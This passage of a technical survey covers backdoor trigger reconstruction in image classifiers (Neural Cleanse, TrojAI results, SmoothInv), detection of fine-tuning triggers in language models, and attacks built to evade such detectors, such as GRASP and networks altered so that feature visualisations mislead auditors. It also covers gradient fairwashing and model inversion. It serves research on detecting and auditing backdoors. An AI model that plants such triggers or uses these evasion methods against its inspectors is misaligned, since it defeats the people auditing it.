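Neural Cleanse replaces the human inspector with a measurement. Wang and colleagues reason that a trigger creates a shortcut into its target class. Moving every image into an ordinary class should take a large change, but moving every image into the infected class takes no more than the trigger itself. For each class in turn, the method therefore looks for the smallest stamp that sends all images there. A stamp consists of a pattern $p$ and a mask $m$, whose values between 0 and 1 determine how much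 of each pixel the pattern replaces:

$$x' = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot p$$

The search minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\ell_t(x')\right] + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss for class $t$ and $\lVert m \rVert_1$ is the sum of the mask's values, roughly the number of pixels replaced.

The method then checks whether any class has an unusually small mask. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains the test, which divides each mask's distance from the median size by 1.4826 times the median of these distances. (For normally distributed sizes, this divisor estimates the standard deviation.) Suppose the masks for five classes cover 12, 50, 55, 60 and 65 pixels. The median is 55, the distances from it are 43, 5, 0, 5 and 10, and their median is 5. The smallest mask scores 43/7.4, or 5.8, and no other scores above 1.4.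 The test assumes that most classes are clean, because otherwise small masks would be normal.

This is nearly the same search as the one for a targeted universal perturbation. A perturbation adds the same $d$ to every image, whereas a stamp changes an image by $m \odot (p - x)$, which depends on what it covers. Sun and Kolter (2023), in *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers*, accordingly describe the problem as finding the smallest universal adversarial patch. For a grey-scale image, the slope of the mean loss with respect to one mask value, starting from an empty mask, is

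$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[(p_i - x_i)\,\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

The search thus begins by averaging loss gradients over clean images, with each pixel's gradient weighted by how much the stamp would change that pixel. The main addition is the penalty on the mask, which gives each class a mask size that can be compared across classes.

### How well does the search work?

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on classifiers of digits, traffic signs and faces, and considered it highly effective. TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme, later tested methods derived from it on a much larger scale, giving competing teams collections of clean and compromised models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) measures success by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random compromised model as more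 suspicious than a random clean one (0.5 for guessing).

| Image-classification round | Purdue | SRI | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 0.91 | – | – |
| August 2020 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| December 2020 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| February 2021 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 |
| September 2022 | – | 0.86 | – |

The best teams' high AUCs don't show that they reconstructed the right triggers. SRI's TopoTrigger, for example, produces many candidate triggers and passes their shapes, colours and success rates to a second network trained on models known to be clean or compromised. Its accuracy rose by about 10% with every tenfold increase in the number of these models. Such a detector could recognise a compromised model from a poor reconstruction of its trigger.

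The search is also slow because it has to run for every class. In a TrojAI round for object detectors, which locate and name objects, teams had ten minutes per model, but Neural Cleanse and similar scanners needed about 50 hours. K-Arm, from the Purdue team, cuts the time by 62 to 99% on image classifiers by focusing on the classes whose candidate triggers are small or shrinking fast.

False alarms are a more basic problem. *Pick your Poison* (2023) describes Neural Cleanse finding almost perfectly effective triggers for classes that had no backdoor. On CIFAR-10, the trigger it found for "airplane" looked like an airplane. This is a good estimate of what the classifier associates with airplanes, but a false alarm for someone looking for a backdoor. The only protection against such false alarms is that natural features usually need larger triggers than backdoors do.

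Purdue's Ex-Ray is designed to separate the two by checking whether a stamp exploits an ordinary difference between classes. Reese and colleagues illustrate this with two people, Alex and Brian, who differ only in their noses. If a stamp makes the model classify pictures of Alex as Brian by changing the same internal units that normally distinguish their noses, Ex-Ray treats the stamp as natural. Ex-Ray raised the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25% but requires clean samples of both classes. The same difficulty applies to Akhtar and Jalwana's pictures, because a map for "castle" should contain natural castle features whether or not the model has a trigger.

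### Averaging over noise around one photograph

Sun and Kolter's method, SmoothInv, tests averaged gradients more directly. It smooths the compromised classifier by averaging its probabilities over 40 noisy copies of the input. Starting from one clean photograph, the method changes the pixels step by step to raise the smoothed probability of the target class, while limiting the total length of the change. Each step therefore follows an averaged gradient. (An optional version first cleans the copies with a diffusion model, which brings in an image prior.)

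For compromised ImageNet classifiers, the resulting patterns caused close to 100% of other images to be classified as the target class, and they looked very similar to the planted patches. Patterns made for uninfected classes hardly worked on other photographs, so Sun and Kolter could identify the infected class by testing each pattern on new images. Averaging over noise can therefore reveal a planted feature without a large collection of clean images. However, the noise is added to a real photograph, so this doesn't show that pure noise would work. Sun and Kolter also focused on patch triggers, so their results don't show how well the method would work on triggers that warp or filter the picture.

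### Can people recognise the trigger?

A reconstructed trigger can work well even if people can't interpret it. To measure this, Casper and colleagues planted 12 triggers, each with a randomly chosen target class, in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

| Kind of trigger | Triggers | Images with the trigger that went to the target class |
|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | Smiley, clownfish, green star, strawberry | 92–98% |
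| Style applied to the whole image | Jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans, wood grain | 82–100% |
| Object already in the photograph | Fork, apple, sandwich, donut | 31–43% |

For each patch, they altered about 400 training images, or one in every 3,000. For the objects, they changed only the labels, for example relabeling photographs containing a fork as "cicada". The classifier's accuracy on clean images fell by 2.9 percentage points.

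They then made pictures for each trigger with nine methods, seven from earlier work and two of their own. Each method produced 100 pictures per trigger, and the researchers kept the ten that best achieved the method's objective. One thousand people took part, 100 for each method and another 100 who saw the pictures from all nine. Each person picked the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

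Even the best single method led people to the right answer only 49% of the time. Four methods did best:

- **CPPN feature visualisation** maximises the class score, but draws the picture with a small network that turns pixel coordinates into colours.
- **Robust feature-level adversaries**, in two versions, adjust an image generator to produce patches that push other photographs into the target class.
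- **SNAFUE** looks for real image patches that activate the classifier in the same way as such synthetic patches.

Feature visualisation with Fourier waves was among the worst methods, and so was TABOR, which adds further penalties to Neural Cleanse. TABOR's developers had already found that it worked poorly on large triggers, and the patches in this test covered 8% of the image. Pictures of individual internal units were less helpful than pictures of the class score. No method worked for the style triggers. Combining all nine methods gave the best average result, though the lead was too small to rule out chance. CLIP answered the same questions less accurately than people did.

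Three of the four best methods used a generator or real images. This is evidence against using weak image priors to start a search for triggers, at least when the trigger is an everyday object. But Casper and colleagues chose triggers that the public would recognise and gave participants a list of options. Both choices favour methods that produce natural-looking images.

In a follow-up competition, entrants had to name four secret objects that also acted as triggers in the same network, this time without a list of options (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024, *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*). The objects were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant.

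| Entry | Approach | Objects named |
|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE | Real image patches | 1 of 4 |
| Prototype Generation | Maximises the class output with very weak priors | 3 of 4 |
| FEUD | Reconstructs a trigger, describes it in words, redraws it with a diffusion model | 3 of 4 |
| TextCAVs | Measures how the class score changes along directions that stand for words | 4 of 4 |
| RFLA-Gen2 | Adjusts an image generator to make patches | 4 of 4 |

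RFLA-Gen2 also beat the 49% record on the original 12 triggers. The style triggers remained undiscovered.

Prototype Generation did well for a method with such weak priors. When its objective was simply to maximise the class score, though, the natural features of the class tended to hide the trigger, a problem that affects class estimates generally. Prototype Generation therefore changed its objective to reward differences between pictures, but natural features still showed through. FEUD and RFLA-Gen2 handle the problem by penalising patterns that resemble the target class.

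The two entries that named all four objects also had the advantage of comparing the compromised network with a clean one. TextCAVs, for example, ranked words by how much more sensitive the compromised network was to them. This removes the natural features of the class, which the two networks share. Many users have no clean model to compare with, and *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) objects that a user who has one could use it instead.

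### Without clean images

Neural Cleanse requires correctly labelled clean images, which a user who has only the weights may lack. DeepInspect, an early alternative, reconstructs substitute training images from the classifier and uses them to search for triggers. According to *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), it appeared to detect backdoors less well than Neural Cleanse. A more recent method, Popovic and colleagues' DeBackdoor, still needs some clean data, but less of it. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports near-perfect detection with clean samples amounting to less than 1% of the training set. DeBackdoor also doesn't need gradients, because it uses only the classifier's outputs.

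*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) ranks every token (a word or part of a word) in a language model's vocabulary using a statistic computed from the fine-tuned model's weights, without running the model on any inputs. The top-ranked token was part of the planted trigger phrase in 12 of 14 models whose attackers had left the inspected layers untouched, and in 10 of 12 whose attackers had retrained those layers on clean data to hide the trigger. The method was less reliable when attackers targeted its rule for choosing which weights to inspect. In eight such models, the trigger still ranked first at some location in the weights, but another token had the highest score overall.

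This success doesn't carry over directly to image classifiers, because a program can rank every entry in a vocabulary, but an image trigger can be any arrangement of pixels.

### Triggers that leave no fixed pattern

Most reconstruction methods look for one small pattern that works on every image. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, show that this makes them miss triggers such as a change of style. A trigger that slightly warps the image, for example, moves existing edges, so it brightens a pixel in one photograph and darkens the same pixel in another. Such a trigger has no single picture that averaging gradients could recover. Wang, Mei and colleagues instead search for the trigger's effect on the network's internal activations. Reese and colleagues report that this method, FeatureRE, detected 93% of cases correctly across several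 datasets and kinds of attack.

Attackers can also interfere with the gradients. TrojAI researchers at Indiana University found that compromised models often respond to a trigger even if it is slightly wrong, which helps a gradient search find the correct one. They built an attack, GRASP, that makes the response more sensitive to small changes in the trigger and defeats gradient-based reconstruction.

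Even when the trigger is an ordinary patch, a pattern that produces the target class may not be the planted one. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (Abad, Franch and colleagues, 2026) shows that many visibly different patterns can activate the same backdoor. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that entrants in a 2023 competition on language models found it much easier to find text that produced the planted output than to recover the planted trigger.

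A backdoor missed by one kind of inspection may still be found by another. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) measured the traces that ten attacks left in images, internal activations and weights. No single attack left the smallest trace in all three. Attacks that changed the image less tended to leave slightly larger traces in the weights, with an average rank correlation of −0.28. A user who finds nothing odd in the class pictures therefore still has reason to examine the activations and weights.

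## Is the estimate faithful to the way the classifier decides?

A method that recovers a planted trigger can still misrepresent everything else the classifier uses. Nobody knows the right answer for ordinary features, so researchers look for indirect signs of error. For example, two classifiers may make the same decisions but produce different pictures, or people who have studied the pictures may still be unable to predict what the classifier will do.

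### Adding the same function to every score

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same function $h(x)$ to every class score multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the probabilities and decisions stay the same for every input. But every score gradient changes by $\nabla h(x)$, which can be anything.

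For the four-pixel classifier, let $h$ be five times the brightness of the first pixel. Ship's row of weights changes from (0, 0.25, 0.2, −0.3) to (5, 0.25, 0.2, −0.3). An estimate made from the ship score would show the first pixel as the main feature of ships, but brightening this pixel makes "ship" less likely because it raises the cat and dog scores more than the ship score. Averaging doesn't fix this, because it adds the mean of $\nabla h$ to every class's estimate.

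The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is immune to this change:

$$\sum_k P_k(\nabla S_k + \nabla h) - (\nabla S_t + \nabla h) = \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k - \nabla S_t$$

The probabilities add up to 1, so the two $\nabla h$ terms cancel. In the example, the loss gradient for cat is still (1.3, 1.8, 2.0, −2.0). The objection therefore doesn't apply to Akhtar and Jalwana's method, which averages loss gradients. It does apply to methods that follow the gradient of a single class score, including the one behind Simonyan and colleagues' class pictures. Those methods could avoid the problem by first subtracting the mean gradient of all the classes.

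*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG-19. In an altered copy of the network, heatmaps computed from the scores highlighted the upper left corner of the picture regardless of the class, while those computed from the probabilities did not change.

The problem can also arise without tampering. Rearranging the formula for the loss gradient gives

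$$\nabla S_t = -\nabla \ell_t + \sum_k P_k \nabla S_k$$

The last term is the same for every class and has no effect on the decision, so the cross-entropy loss doesn't constrain it. Srinivas and Fleuret treat the exponential of a score as the unnormalised joint probability of an image and a class, which makes the last term the gradient of the log-probability of the image itself. On this reading, a picture that maximises a class score partly shows which images the network implicitly assigns a high probability.

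To test this idea, they trained four versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. One had an extra training objective that brought its implicit image probabilities closer to the real distribution of images, and another had one that moved them further away. They then made pictures by maximising class scores and had a separately trained classifier label them.

| Training | Test accuracy | Pictures assigned to the intended class |
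|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| With a penalty on large gradients | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| Closer to the real distribution | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Further from the real distribution | 74.9% | 16.4% |

The networks' accuracies differ by at most six points, while the success of their pictures varies by more than 60. So a classifier can be accurate and still produce poor class pictures. But the extra objectives may also have changed how the networks decide, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the shared term.

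### How much can a ripple change the average?

Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that loss gradients are unreliable too, but for a different reason. They add a small, rapidly varying term to the loss, such as $e \sin(mx)$ in each pixel. With $e = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, each pixel's term never exceeds 0.001, but its slope varies between −10 and 10.

As with Tansley and colleagues' function, averaging smooths out the swings, and for Gaussian noise one can calculate how little remains. Let $r(x)$ be any smooth term whose size never exceeds $e$, and let $u$ be any direction of length 1. By Stein's identity, adding $r$ to a class score shifts its averaged gradient in the direction $u$ by

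$$u \cdot \mathbb{E}[\nabla r(x)] = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\, \mathbb{E}\left[u \cdot (x - \mu)\; r(x)\right]$$

Since $r$ is never larger than $e$, the size of the right-hand side is at most $e/\sigma^2$ times the mean absolute value of $u \cdot (x - \mu)$. This quantity is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so its mean absolute value is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$. Therefore

$$\left|\, u \cdot \mathbb{E}[\nabla r(x)] \,\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e}{\sigma} \approx 0.8\,\frac{e}{\sigma}$$

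The bound does not depend on the speed of the ripple. If we choose $u$ to point along the shift, the bound covers the total length of the shift over all pixels. With $e = 0.001$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the averaged gradient moves by at most 0.008, although the gradient at one input could change by 10 or more. If terms of this size affect every score, the loss changes by at most $2e$, so the bound for the averaged loss gradient doubles.

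The same bound applies to SmoothGrad, which *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) defines using Gaussian noise centred on one input. The bound also holds for an average over noisy copies of many photographs, because it holds for each photograph separately. It is not guaranteed for photographs without added noise.

The bound applies to an exact average, but a real one uses a limited number of inputs. A slope that swings between −10 and 10 has a typical size of about 7, so an average over 10,000 inputs would still be off by about 0.07 in that direction. Reducing this error to 0.008 would take nearly 800,000 inputs. More importantly, $r$ has to be small on the noise inputs. If two classifiers agree on photographs but differ greatly on noise, their averages over noise can differ greatly too.

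### What training leaves undetermined

Training checks a classifier only on data, and real data fill a tiny part of the space of possible inputs. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) shows how much a classifier can vary outside that part. In one example, a bank decides on loans with a linear classifier that gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, so the classifier's gradient reveals the discrimination.

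The bank now adds the applicant's taxes as a third input. If taxes are always 40% of income, then 0.4 times income minus taxes is zero for every real applicant. The bank can therefore add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decisions. The weights on gender, income and taxes become 0.9, 400.1 and −1,000, so gender appears not to matter.

Neither averaging the gradients nor using the loss would reveal how the bank's classifier decides. The score gradient is the same at every input, so any average of it is just as misleading, and the loss gradient is a multiple of the same weights. The bound doesn't help because the added term is large for any made-up applicant whose taxes don't match their income.

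Anders and colleagues assume that images lie on a smooth surface with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$ dimensions. They prove that for any classifier there is another that gives the same outputs everywhere on the surface but has almost any chosen gradients. This is possible because the outputs on the surface fix the gradient only along it, and nearly all directions lead away from it. If no gradient component is larger than 0.5, the mean squared difference between the new classifier's gradients and the chosen ones is at most $d/D$. If photographs had 1,000 dimensions, this would be less than 0.007 for a 224-by-224 colour image.

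The theorem shows that such classifiers exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Ordinary training doesn't constrain the gradients in those directions either, though, so they must depend partly on the architecture and the random starting weights.

Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the data surface. In the bank's case, this gives weights of about 0.9, 0.09 and 0.03 for both the original and the altered classifier, and the discrimination is visible again. But the method requires knowing which combinations of inputs occur in real data. Someone without the training data would have to estimate the surface from proxy images.

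Noise images are far from anything the classifier was trained on, so training hasn't determined its outputs or gradients there. An estimate made from noise may therefore describe behaviour that never matters in use. One test is to add the finished pattern to photographs and see whether the classifier gives the intended output. Zhang and colleagues' patterns usually passed this test when made with unrelated photographs, but failed it when made with noise. Passing shows how the classifier treats altered photographs, which is what matters for a trigger, but it's weaker evidence about why the classifier recognises a castle in an unaltered photograph.

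### Networks altered to show false pictures

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, used this freedom to make feature visualisation misleading. They altered a trained Inception-V1 network so that it responded normally to photographs but differently to the artificial images produced during the search. This swapped the pictures for the 1,000 classes, so the picture for one class could show the features of an unrelated one. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.146% to 68.744%.

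Optimised images activate a network's units much more strongly than photographs do. Another alteration used this difference to make the feature visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 look almost the same, without changing the network's accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues think such tampering may rarely be plausible in practice, but they warn regulators and other outsiders against relying on feature visualisation to audit a network they did not train.

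Averaging over pure noise should be open to the same kind of deception, since noise is easy to tell from photographs. Gradients at unaltered photographs can also be manipulated, as the bank's classifier shows, but noisy photographs offer more protection. If the altered classifier's scores stay within $e$ of the original's on them, the bound limits the change in the averaged score gradient to $0.8e/\sigma$. To change the average by more, an attacker has to change the outputs on noisy photographs, which a user may notice. For example, adding a little independent noise to income and taxes would make the bank's decisions erratic.

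### Do artificial and natural images take the same path?

Tampering shows that a network can process artificial and natural images differently. Geirhos and colleagues also looked for such a difference in an unaltered Inception-V1. They made pictures of its classes with Olah and colleagues' method and recorded which units each picture activated in every layer. They measured the rank correlation between these activations and those for photographs of the same class, and scaled it so that 1 is the average for two photographs from the same class and 0 is the average for two from different classes.

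The similarity was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, where a picture of a cat had no more in common with cat photographs than a photograph of a pizza did. It rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

This is good evidence that the pictures reach a high class score in an unusual way. But a score of 0 doesn't prove that a picture contains none of the right features. Photographs of different classes share lighting, smooth surfaces and ordinary backgrounds, which the artificial pictures mostly lack. A picture could lose this general similarity but gain some features of the class, and the two effects could cancel out. An accurate line drawing of a cat might get a low score for the same reason.

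A high score wouldn't prove that a picture is faithful either, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. Görgün and colleagues optimize their pictures to match the activations of real photographs, so the pictures should score well almost by design. The test would be more informative for pictures such as Akhtar and Jalwana's, which are made without copying activations from photographs of the class.

### How much does a maximum reveal?

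Geirhos and colleagues also prove that the inputs with the highest and lowest outputs say little about other inputs, even if one knows those outputs exactly. Consider two functions of two inputs, each between 0 and 1:

$$f(x) = 0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2 \qquad\qquad g(x) = 0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$$

When x and y range from 0 to 1, the linear functions 0.9x + 0.1y and 0.1x + 0.9y both have a maximum of 1 at (1, 1) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 0). A visualisation that shows only these extremes is the same for both functions, but at (1, 0) their outputs are 0.9 and 0.1. If linear functions can be confused like this, neural networks can too. Among the kinds of functions the researchers considered, only constant functions and linear functions of a single input always let a viewer predict the output exactly from such a visualisation.

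An averaged gradient distinguishes these functions, giving (0.9, 0.1) for one and (0.1, 0.9) for the other. A search with a penalty on length also distinguishes them, because it returns a multiple of the weights. The theorem is therefore an argument against relying on maxima, and it doesn't cover every method of class estimation. Averaging can still be ambiguous, because a function with two detectors can have the same averaged gradient as a plain weighted sum.

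A related ambiguity affects attempts to reconstruct an image from a network's internal activations. Many images can produce the same activations, so the starting point and the image prior help to determine which one the search returns (Shu, 2026, *From Preimage Search to Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*). Shu also warns against treating a reconstructed image as evidence of cause and effect, and intervened directly on internal features to find out which ones matter for a decision. In all 48 settings tested, intervening on the groups of features that counted most in favour of a prediction reduced the classifier's preference for it more than intervening on random groups did.

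### Features that leak from other pictures

Even when nobody has manipulated a classifier, its gradient at a real image can highlight parts of the image that it doesn't rely on. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset called BlockMNIST to test this. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half of the images and at the bottom in the rest.

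Standard networks classified 99.99% of the test images correctly, and blanking out the square almost never changed their answers. Yet their gradients highlighted both the digit and the square. Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient for one image also showed where the digit appears in other images, an effect they call feature leakage. To test this, they made a second dataset in which the digit was always at the top. The gradients of networks trained on it highlighted only the digit.

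They also prove that leakage can occur in a simplified setting. Each input has $d$ blocks. The signal that determines the class appears in one of the first $d/2$, chosen at random, and all the other blocks contain only noise. For a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width, some classifier with the largest possible margin between the classes has a loss gradient that is the same size in all of the first $d/2$ blocks and zero in the rest. The gradient therefore distinguishes the blocks that can contain the signal from those that never do, but it doesn't show which block contains the signal in a particular input. In experiments, networks with 10,000 hidden units behaved the same way.

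Leakage is an error when explaining a single image, but it matters much less in a class estimate, which aims to find all the places and forms in which the classifier can detect the class. In the theorem's setting, the gradient at a single input already marks every relevant block, but it doesn't show that one signal is enough. A class estimate for BlockMNIST might contain two zeros, one above the other, although no image in the dataset has two.

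Shah and colleagues found a more worrying result with ordinary photographs. They ranked the pixels of each image by the size of their gradients, kept a fixed share, blanked out the rest and trained new networks on the resulting images. For standard ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, when fewer than 40% of the pixels were kept, networks trained on the pixels with the largest gradients were *less* accurate than those trained on the pixels with the smallest. For robust classifiers, the pixels with the largest gradients were more useful, as expected.

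The new networks measure how much information about the label the remaining pixels contain, which may differ from the information the first network used. The shape of the blanked-out area could also reveal the class. Still, the result is a strong reason not to assume that the brightest parts of a gradient picture matter most.

### Can people predict the network from its pictures?

If a picture explains a network, people who have seen it should be better at predicting what the network will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with units inside Inception-V1. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a unit, either Olah and colleagues' visualisations or real photographs, and then chose which of two other photographs would activate it more.

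The task was easy, because one of the two photographs activated the unit very strongly and the other very weakly. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) made it harder by showing versions of one photograph, each with a square covering a different part. Participants had to choose the version that still activated the unit strongly, so they had to know which part mattered.

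| Task | No reference pictures | Visualisations | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two photographs | Close to 50% | 82% | 92% |
| The same, with one reference picture | not given | 65% | 73% |
| Choose between two covered versions | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

The visualisations contain some information about the units, but real photographs were as good or better. In the harder task, people scored only seven points higher with visualisations than without any pictures. Simple rules, such as choosing the version in which the main object is still visible, reached 63%. Experts did no better than lay participants in the easier task.

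Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the easier task to nine networks and collected over 130,000 responses from more than 1,900 people. Participants were right about 80% of the time for every network when shown real photographs, and visualisations always helped them less. Newer and larger networks were no easier to understand than Inception-V1, from almost a decade earlier. Accuracy fell sharply when the photographs activated the units less extremely, so the 80% overstates how well participants understood the units.

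These studies tested units inside networks. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) tested pictures of the classes themselves, which is closer to testing class estimates. The 174 participants saw two copies of a photograph with different parts covered and chose the one they thought would give the higher class score. The experiment covered 19 classes and three networks.

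Olah and colleagues' visualisations did not help significantly more than a blank space. Fel and colleagues' own method, MACO, multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2 or 2.5, depending on whether the researchers masked the unimportant parts of the picture. That would raise a person's accuracy from 60% without pictures to about 75% or 79% with them.

This is the best evidence here that a class picture can help people predict a classifier, but a participant who recognises a peacock in the picture can also succeed by choosing the photograph in which more of the peacock is visible. The word "peacock" might have helped just as much, and the control group didn't get the class names, so the experiment can't show whether the pictures taught participants anything about the classifier beyond the name of the class.

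Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic picture may not explain the network well. When they removed the random cropping and noise from their method, the pictures' class score more than doubled, but they became less like real images of the class. Fel and colleagues also note that a picture may have to look unnatural to reveal a misleading cue that the network uses.

None of these studies tested averaged gradients. A useful experiment would compare how well people predict the classifier's outputs from Akhtar and Jalwana's pictures with how well they predict them from the class name alone, and would include photographs that the classifier gets wrong. If a picture helps people predict those mistakes, it must contain information about the classifier.

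### What do recognisable patterns prove?

Robust classifiers did better than standard ones in several of these tests. On BlockMNIST, the robust classifiers' gradients highlighted only the digit. In the nine-network study, Zimmermann and colleagues found that visualisations of a robust ResNet-50 were significantly more helpful than those of a standard one, though real photographs helped far more.

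According to Akhtar and colleagues, perturbations that fool robust classifiers contain recognisable features of the target class, while those that fool standard classifiers look like noise. Researchers disagree about what this difference means. Engstrom and colleagues take it as a sign that standard classifiers represent images very differently from people, and propose robust training as the remedy. This view fits Ilyas and colleagues' finding that standard classifiers use predictive patterns that people can't see.

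Akhtar and colleagues reply that recognisable shapes also appear with standard classifiers if one makes the perturbation for many images and a fixed target class. They argue that this weakens the case for misalignment. They also find it paradoxical that a classifier could be so accurate at human tasks if its representation did not match human perception.

Standard classifiers do respond to some patterns that people can recognise, so the presence of such patterns can't be what sets robust classifiers apart. Park and colleagues found recognisable shapes without the refinement step, so that step can't be the whole explanation. The shared function in the scores can't explain the shapes either, because the method follows loss gradients.

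Even if the estimate shows recognisable patterns, the classifier may not respond mainly to them, since it may also use patterns people can't see. It can still be accurate when it does, because those patterns can predict labels well. Averaging over many images also favours the recognisable patterns, although Park and colleagues' new networks learned far more from single-image patterns.

A shape that people recognise may affect the classifier for a different reason than they suppose. Park and colleagues' robust classifier did not respond to the bird heads in patterns made for a standard classifier. Perhaps the standard classifier was responding to fine texture within the heads, or the robust classifier needed a more complete bird.

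Robust training produces a different classifier, usually a less accurate one, whose clearer pictures don't show how an existing classifier decides. To test whether a standard classifier relies on the turrets in its castle picture, one would have to remove the turrets from real photographs of castles and compare the drop in castle probability with the drop from removing an equally large area elsewhere.

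## What can the estimates reveal about the training data?

A hospital that shares a classifier but not the patient scans used to train it expects those scans to stay private. Someone who can make pictures from the classifier alone might breach that privacy, because much of what the pictures show came from the training images.

An estimate could reveal four kinds of information about the training data. It could show a trait of the class, such as the turrets of castles, or a shortcut in the data, such as a watermark that happened to be on many of the castle photographs. If all the images in a class show the same person, it could show that person's likeness. It could also reproduce an individual training example, such as one patient's scan. A method that recovers traits of a class may still be unable to recover individual examples.

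Traits are the easiest to recover, and even Borji and Lin's averages of white noise looked like digits. Shortcuts can also appear, as when Hu and colleagues inverted a classifier and got birds with mountains and lakes behind them. A shortcut can reveal more sensitive information than the class itself because it reflects how someone gathered the data. If the picture for "pneumonia" contained the label of one ward's X-ray machine, a viewer could guess where the pneumonia scans came from. A planted trigger is also a shortcut, and finding one suggests that somebody altered the training images. But a pattern in a picture can also come from an image prior or a quirk of one classifier, so it is only a clue about the data.

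### Two training sets, one classifier

Individual examples are harder to recover because different training sets can produce the same classifier. Linear discriminant analysis, a method for training a linear classifier, uses only the mean of each class, the variance within the classes and each class's share of the examples. Suppose each input is a single number, and one training set has castles at 2 and 4 and ships at −2 and −4. Another has castles at 1.78, 3 and 4.22, and ships at the corresponding negative values. The two sets have the same class means and shares and almost the same variance within the classes, so they produce almost the same classifier.

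In both sets, the castles have a mean of 3, the ships have a mean of −3, and the variance within each class is 1. (The outer values are rounded from 3 ± √1.5, and the variance divides by the number of examples.) Each class makes up half of the data. Both sets therefore give the same scores:

$$S_{\text{castle}}(x) = 3x - 4.5 + \log\tfrac{1}{2} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{ship}}(x) = -3x - 4.5 + \log\tfrac{1}{2}$$

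The averaged gradient of the castle score is 3 for any probing distribution. Feature visualisation and model inversion can't distinguish the two training sets either, because the classifiers are identical. If an attacker guesses that one of the castles was at 3, the class mean, the guess is exactly right for one training set and wrong for the other, and no test of the classifier could show which set was used. So even a perfect match with a training example may be only a good guess at what is typical.

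A deep network learns more than means and variances, so two training sets rarely produce exactly the same network. But a class estimate discards most of what the network contains. ImageNet has about 1,200 training images per class, and a class estimate has only as many numbers as one image, so it could contain one of those images but not all of them.

### One image per class

In the opposite case, the estimate is almost a copy of a training image. Take a linear classifier with $K$ classes, no biases and all its weights at zero, and give it one training image per class. All the scores are zero at first, so softmax gives every class a probability of $1/K$. For image $x_k$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights of class $c$ is $(1/K - 1)\,x_k$ if the image belongs to that class and $x_k/K$ if it doesn't. Adding up the gradients for all the images and taking one step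 of size η against the total gives

$$w_c = \eta\left(x_c - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k x_k\right)$$

The weights for a class are its training image minus the mean of all the images, times a constant η. With three images of four pixels each, (9, 0, 0, 3), (0, 9, 0, 3) and (0, 0, 9, 3), the mean is (3, 3, 3, 3). If η = 1, the first class has weights (6, −3, −3, 0). The weights lack only what the images have in common, which here is the brightness of the fourth pixel. The gradient of the score equals the weights at every input, so averaging it over pure noise would return the training image minus the mean.

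With 50 images in each class, the same step gives the mean of the class minus the mean of all the images. The result may be a recognisable face if the 50 images are passport photographs of one person, but it is a blur if they show different castles from different angles.

### Recovering a face from a name

The term "model inversion" comes from medicine. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) studied models that recommend a dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from a patient's background and genes. An attacker who had the model and some demographic information about a patient could predict the patient's genetic markers. To do this, the attacker looks for the markers that best fit the model's response and whatever else they know.

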